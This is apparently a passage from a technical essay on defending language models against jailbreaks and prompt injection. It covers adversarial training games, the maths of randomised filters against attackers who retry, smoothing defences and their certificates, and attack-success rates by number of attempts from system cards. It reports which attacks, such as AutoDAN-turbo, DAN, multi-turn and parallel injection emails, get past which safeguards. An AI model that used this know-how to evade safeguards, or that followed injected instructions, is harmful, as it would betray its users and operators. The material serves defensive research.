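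The next table compares the training partner's success rates with those of another readable attack. The requests, judges and numbers of attempts differ, so only large gaps are informative.

| Defender | Training partner | Another readable attack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | Near 0% | 66.9%, AutoDAN-turbo |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 54.7%, AutoDAN-turbo |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3% | 10.0%, TAP |
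| AdvGame, Llama 3.1-8B | 9.7% | 42.0%, DAN |

Liu and colleagues cite their defender's near-perfect record in training as a sign that it was approaching the safe region that their theory predicts. This is weak evidence, because their baseline defender, trained only on fixed prompts, also became almost perfectly harmless in training, which they attribute to overfitting. X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a request over several turns, also succeeded against the Self-RedTeam model on 80% of 50 harmful requests. The game used in training didn't include multi-turn attacks, although it allowed prompts like AutoDAN-turbo's.

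Harder requests do not fully explain the gap for MAGIC. Its defender answered 13.4% of the same HarmBench requests harmfully when they were undisguised, and 54.7% when AutoDAN-turbo disguised them. *MAGIC* also reports that, on 600 other requests, an untrained attacker succeeded against the trained defender 10.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the trained attacker. At an equilibrium, no other attacker should do better than the trained one, but a difference of nine requests could be due to chance.

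*MAGIC* uses a different test, pairing attackers and defenders from different stages of training, to infer that the game reached an equilibrium. This test can detect forgetting because it brings back old attackers. But all the attackers come from the same run, so the test can't detect a family of attacks that the run never explored. As in the game with two separate families of attacks, training can settle down while a much stronger attack remains.

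AdvGame's results for Qwen are the most encouraging. With ten attempts per request, the AdvGame attacker succeeded about as often as TAP and more often than PAIR, so neither search revealed a large weakness that the attacker had not found. GCG, which produces unreadable prompts, succeeded on 25.3% of requests, but Paulus and colleagues deliberately excluded such attacks from their game. For Llama, ready-made DAN prompts worked 42% of the time, so the attacker had failed to find a large family of readable jailbreaks.

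Training a new attacker at this scale wouldn't take much compute, since a complete Self-RedTeam run takes about two to four hours on four processors. Liu and colleagues already trained an attacker against a fixed defender to study the diversity of the attacks. Applying the same procedure to the finished defender, with several random starts and a judge that wasn't used in training, would provide the missing test.

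## Randomised defences against attackers who can try many times

The value of a zero-sum game limits how often a single attack succeeds, but someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can often send hundreds of prompts and needs only one to work. Choosing a model or filter at random helps because the attacker can't know which one will handle the next prompt, but an attacker who can retry can guess again.

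### Five attempts against two filters

In the example with filters A and B, the best attack on filter B alone succeeds 60% of the time, and drawing filter A a third of the time lowers this to 43.3%. Suppose the attacker has five attempts and wins if any of them succeeds. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent once the filter and the attack are fixed, for instance because the model samples a new response each time.

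If the company redraws the filter for every attempt, all five attempts fail with probability $(17/30)^5\approx0.058$, so the attacker wins 94.2% of the time. If the company uses only filter B, the attacker repeats attack 2 and wins with probability $1-0.4^5$, or 99.0%.

The company could instead draw one filter for each user and keep it. An attacker who used attack 1 five times would then win only 78.2% of the time, because most users get filter B, which is fairly strong against that attack. But the attacker can cover both filters by using attack 1 twice and attack 2 three times, and then wins with probability

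$$1-\Big[\tfrac13(0.1)^2(0.9)^3+\tfrac23(0.8)^2(0.4)^3\Big]\ \approx\ 0.970.$$

| Attempts | Filter B every time | Filter redrawn for each attempt | One draw kept for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 67.9% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Randomising lowers the attacker's chance of success by 16.7 percentage points if the attacker has one attempt. With five attempts, the reduction is 4.8 points if the company redraws the filter for each attempt and 2.0 points if it keeps one draw per user. On average, the attacker needs 1.7 attempts to beat filter B and 2.3 to beat the redrawn mixture.

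No other schedule for using the two filters one at a time would do better. Let $v$ be the value of the single-attempt game. A defender who redraws its equilibrium mix holds every attempt to a success rate of at most $v$, whatever happened before. An attacker who redraws its own mix gets at least $v$ each time. The game with $n$ attempts therefore has the value

$$1-(1-v)^n.$$

The minimax theorem still holds for this longer game, but the single-attempt value $v$ has to be tiny for the result to be reassuring. To keep an attacker with 100 attempts below a 5% chance of success, the defender needs $v$ to be about 0.05%.

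Drawing one model at random and keeping it can be even worse than redrawing for each attempt, if each model always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. Suppose the company chooses between two models with equal probability, and each model is fooled by a different prompt, as in the examples with a matching penny gap. An attacker who tries both prompts always succeeds if the company keeps the same model, but only 75% of the time if it redraws the model before each attempt.

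Running both filters and blocking whatever either one blocks would still be more effective than picking one at random, since an attacker with five attempts would get past the pair at most 67.2% of the time.

### Limits on attempts, and detection

Limiting the number of attempts preserves more of the gain from randomising. With a limit of two, redrawing the filter still lowers the attacker's chance by 16 percentage points. A limit also works better when single attempts rarely succeed. Halving the success rate per attempt from 0.2% to 0.1% lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts by nearly half, from 18.1% to 9.5%.

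Detection has a similar effect. Suppose that the company notices each failed attempt with probability $d$ and then blocks the attacker for good, but sets no other limit. If an attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the attacker's overall chance $P$ satisfies $P=s+(1-s)(1-d)P$, so

$$P\ =\ \frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,d}.$$

With $d=0.5$, the attacker eventually beats filter B 75% of the time and the redrawn mixture 60.5% of the time, a difference of 14.5 points. With $d=0.1$, the figures are 93.8% and 88.4%, a difference of only 5.3 points. The calculation assumes that a blocked attacker can't return under another name, whereas someone with ten accounts effectively has ten chances.

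### Sending the same input again

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest kind of persistence, in which the attacker resubmits the same input. They call the resulting weakness the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking after their parents have refused.

Suppose a random image classifier labels an attacked image correctly with probability $p$. It gets the image right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, makes the classifier give the same answer every time, and that answer is correct with probability $p$ over the choice of seed. If $p=0.9$, submitting the image ten times fools the random version at least once with probability 65%, compared with 10% for the fixed version.

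The inequality holds only on average over seeds, though Lucas and colleagues state it as if it held for every image. With an unlucky seed, the fixed version can always get an image wrong that the random version usually gets right, and an attacker who finds such an image can use it repeatedly.

Fixing a language model's seed would make it give the same response every time it receives the same prompt. This would stop attackers from resending a jailbreak until it works, but they could still change a few words each time. If every new wording gives an independent outcome, fixing the seed doesn't help against these attackers, and the formula $1-(1-s)^n$ still applies.

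### How smoothing works

A different way to use randomness is to run the model many times and combine the results. Researchers call this smoothing. For a language model, it takes three steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and alter each one at random, for example by changing some characters or words.
2. Run the model on each copy and have a judge label the response as a refusal or an answer.
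3. Refuse if most of the copies led to a refusal, and answer otherwise.

The hope is that jailbreaks depend on their exact wording more than ordinary requests do, so most altered copies of a jailbreak will fail.

Suppose that each of 11 copies independently gets a safe outcome with probability 0.7. At least six of them are safe with probability

$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}(0.7)^j(0.3)^{11-j}\ \approx\ 0.92.$$

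But if each copy's chance of a safe outcome is 0.4, the same vote lowers it to 0.25, because voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common.

| Chance that one copy is safe | Vote of 11 copies | Vote of 101 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.92 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Adding copies makes the defence nearly deterministic, which is why it can hold up against repeated attempts. With just one altered copy and a 0.7 chance of safety, an attacker who sent the prompt five times would succeed 83% of the time. The vote of 11 lowers this to 33%, and the vote of 101 to less than 0.01%. For a prompt with a 0.4 chance of safety per copy, retrying works almost every time with or without the vote of 11. An attacker looks for a prompt whose altered copies mostly still work, because such a prompt reliably beats the vote.

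Experiments on images support the idea that the benefit of smoothing comes from averaging. Lucas and colleagues compared smoothing that drew new noise for every prediction with smoothing that reused the same noise. When an attacker searched for a harmful change to the image, the two versions were about equally robust once each vote used around five noisy copies, far fewer than the 100 used in the original method. When the attacker only resubmitted images, the version with new noise did worse at every number of copies tested, including 100.

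They found a partial exception in DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating network. DiffPure kept 88% accuracy under attack with new noise each time, but 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and three patterns matched the random version, so DiffPure benefited from some variation in the noise but didn't need new noise each time.

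### What a smoothing certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a specified set can change a system's decision. The vote alone doesn't provide one, because the calculation starts from the chance that a copy of the attacked prompt is safe, and that chance depends on the attack.

For images, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) explains the missing step using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If an attacker changes an image only slightly, noisy copies of the original and of the attacked image have nearly the same distribution. Suppose the distance between these distributions is at most 0.3 and noisy copies of the original are labelled correctly 90% of the time. Noisy copies of the attacked image must then be labelled correctly at least 60% of the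 time, so a majority vote over enough of them will almost certainly be right.

The usual method for images adds small random numbers, called Gaussian noise, to every pixel. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that this has no clear meaning for words, and instead proposes random ablation, which removes parts of the input at random.

The same comparison works for a simple kind of ablation. Suppose a prompt has $m$ tokens, the defence keeps $k$ of them at random, and the attacker has replaced at most $r$ tokens. If none of the replaced tokens is among those kept, the ablated copies of the original and the attacked prompt are identical. The chance of a safe outcome can therefore change by at most

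$$\Delta\ =\ 1-\binom{m-r}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

If a request has 100 tokens, of which the defence keeps 10 in each copy and the attacker replaces 5, $\Delta$ is about 0.42. If copies of the original harmful request are safe more than 92% of the time, copies of any such attacked version are then certified to be safe more than half the time. However, keeping only 10 of 100 tokens would make many harmless requests unintelligible. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request, because $r=m$ makes $\Delta$ equal to 1.

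SmoothLLM, which Robey and others introduced in 2023, was the first well-known smoothing defence for language models. Its guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once $k$ or more characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because attack success falls gradually as more characters change. It replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes, and used two known types of attack, GCG and PAIR, to estimate how fast success falls. This guarantee is more believable, but it applies only to attacks that are at least as fragile as it assumes.

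### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

Altering a prompt at random can also stop the model from understanding harmless requests. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a repair step. The method changes characters or words in several copies of the prompt, then repairs each copy with one of seven operations, such as spell-checking, translating, summarising or paraphrasing. The model responds to the repaired copies. If most of them get an answer, the system returns the model's response to the original prompt, so the user doesn't receive an answer to a garbled question. Otherwise it returns one of the refusals.

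Their theorem concerns the probability $\alpha$ that a single altered copy of a harmful prompt gets a refusal. With $N$ copies, the system refuses with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\varepsilon}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent outcomes is likely to be from its expected value. For 10 copies and a 95% chance of refusal, the condition requires $\alpha\ge0.89$. An exact calculation shows that $\alpha=0.70$ is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight.

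The more important question is whether $\alpha$ is high enough for the prompt the attacker chooses. The theorem takes $\alpha$ as given. To connect $\alpha$ to the strength of the disruption, Lin and colleagues assume that a jailbreak always works when unaltered and that the refusal probability rises by at least $L$ per unit increase in the share $q$ of the prompt they alter. They call $L$ a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change and doesn't ensure that it rises. If a jailbreak's meaning survives both paraphrasing and a few changed words, $\alpha$ could stay low at every permitted $q$, and the theorem would then provide no guarantee.

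The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The attack columns give the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded. Only "Adapted PAIR" targeted the defended system; the other attacks used prompts written against the undefended model. The last column shows how often the model followed the precise instructions in a set of harmless requests.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Adapted PAIR | Instructions followed |
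|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | not applicable | 61.6% |
| Erase-and-Check | 10.3% | 6% | 34% | 6% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 28% | 31.3% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 12% | 58.0% |

The repair step preserves most of the model's usefulness, which SmoothLLM cuts by about half. These figures are for the version that uses a small trained network to pick the repair for each prompt. With randomly chosen repairs, the share of instructions followed drops to 52.4%, and PAIR succeeds on 20% of requests. The defence is much weaker against AutoDAN-Turbo than against GCG, whose strings of odd tokens are easy to break, but on Llama-2 it still reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success from 31% to 1%.

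Adapting PAIR to the defence raised its success rate by only two percentage points on Qwen and four, to 16%, on GPT-3.5-turbo. But Lin and colleagues didn't adapt AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest of the three attacks on the defended Qwen model. Attacks adapted to a particular defence have overturned many published claims of robustness, so 38% may be too optimistic.

Running ten copies takes 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single copy. Two copies take 1.6 seconds and did almost as well as ten against GCG on Llama-2. Averaging over two copies has too little effect to explain this, but the system refuses when the vote is tied, so with two copies it refuses if either one does. If each copy had a 0.4 chance of refusing, two copies would lead to a refusal 64% of the time and ten copies 37% of the time. A harmless prompt with the same chance of refusal would be refused just as often.

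The theorem can't explain why the two-copy version succeeds either. Even if every altered copy got a refusal, the highest refusal rate the theorem's condition could certify with two copies is 63%.

### Replacing random draws with fixed ones

If smoothing works by averaging, a company should be able to choose the random changes once, publish them, and reuse them for every prompt. Ahmadi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for classifiers with two labels. They draw $t$ sets of random choices in advance and let the resulting $t$ classifiers vote. The attacker may know all the draws before choosing an attack.

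Take an example on which every permitted attack fools the random classifier with probability at most $\tfrac12-\eta$ per draw. For any one attack, the chance that $t$ draws produce a wrong majority is at most $e^{-2\eta^2t}$. If there are $|\mathcal A|$ permitted attacks, the chance that any of them beats the vote is at most

$$|\mathcal A|\,e^{-2\eta^2 t}.$$

The required number of draws therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of attacks. With $\eta=0.2$ and a million permitted rewrites of a request, 288 draws bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. Reaching the same bound for all $10^{5000}$ prompts in the earlier illustration would take about 144,000 draws. The system has to run every draw for every prompt, so the defence still takes a lot of compute if the attacker can write anything.

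The fixed classifier's guarantee is somewhat weaker than the random one's. If the random classifier has a worst-case loss of $\varepsilon$, the share of examples on which some attack fools it with probability at least $\tfrac12-\eta$ can't exceed $2\varepsilon/(1-2\eta)$. The fixed classifier, which takes a majority vote, may fail on all of these examples. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.2$, the bound rises from 0.1 for the random classifier to about 0.33 for the fixed one. Part of this increase comes from using a simple majority, because the best voting threshold need not be one half.

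The fixed vote's weaker single-attempt bound may be worth accepting against an attacker who can retry, because it already covers every permitted attack and so doesn't grow with the number of attempts. A random classifier with a loss of 0.1 on every example would be fooled within ten attempts 65% of the time, while the fixed vote would almost never be fooled.

Ahmadi and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs, using networks with some random, untrained filters in the first layer. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed filters, and took a majority vote. The vote was 63.0% accurate under PGD attacks, compared with 62.5% for a vote of 30 runs with newly drawn filters. Under AutoAttack the figures were 67.0% and 65.9%. Fixing the filters did not lower accuracy here, but the small gain may come from training the 11 networks separately. Both defences scored higher under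 AutoAttack, which is meant to be the stronger test, so the attacks may have been poorly suited to them.

### Attack success by number of attempts

Some AI companies now report how the risk of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. The most detailed figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attacker is usually a third party rather than the user, but still needs only one success.

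Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that people submitted in public competitions. The last column of the table applies the formula $1-(1-s)^{15}$ to the average single-attempt rate $s$.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts by the formula |
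|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

For Fable 5.1, the last column uses the unrounded rate of five successes in 7,124 runs. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and the rate for most others was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released a newer version, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

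These rates depend heavily on the attacks in the benchmark. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. The September report, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks among other changes, gave a rate of 4.8% for the same model. On the earlier version, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

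The formula tends to overestimate the risk because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If scenario $i$ gives way with probability $s_i$ at each independent attempt, the average chance of a success in $n$ attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[1-(1-s_i)^n\big]\ \le\ 1-(1-\bar s)^n,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the $s_i$. Suppose the average rate is 10%. If every scenario has a 10% rate, ten attempts succeed 65% of the time. If a tenth of the scenarios always give way and the rest never do, ten attempts succeed only 10% of the time.

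According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that earlier model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. A single-attempt rate therefore isn't enough to work out the risk from a persistent attacker, so developers need to measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

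Safeguards can also look much better when success is counted per attempt rather than per scenario. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The September card gives both counts for coding agents, using Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains. Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. MixAT similarly counts a request as lost if any attack works. The "probes" are detectors that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it. All the models in the table used extended thinking.

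| Attacker | Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Broken scenarios, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Broken scenarios, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Earlier Shade | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Earlier Shade | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
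| Stronger Shade | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, probes cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters but protected only two more scenarios. Similarly, with the two filters, a large gain on one attempt nearly disappeared over five. Against the earlier attacker, the probes reduced success per attempt to about 2%, low enough to protect 13 more scenarios even over 200 attempts.

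Most of the failures recorded for Fable 5.1 in these coding tests came from another model. When a classifier detects possible cybersecurity content, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, it passed on about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks were among them. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups contain different requests, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others. But it does show that letting a request's content affect which model answers it creates a risk that choosing the model at random avoids.

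Anthropic calls the coding test deliberately permissive. The attacker trains on the same scenarios as the test, whereas real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection with each attempt. Anthropic also warns in the card that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The computer-use test also allows 200 attempts in each of its 14 scenarios. Only two of the 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, each in a different scenario. In a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts in each, attacks succeeded in ten scenarios without safeguards and in none with the strongest safeguards on.

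Detection hinders an attacker less when the attempts happen in parallel. As Anthropic notes, an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each email independently had a 0.1% chance of working, at least one would succeed with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A limit on attempts per user wouldn't prevent this, because each user's agent would read the email only once.
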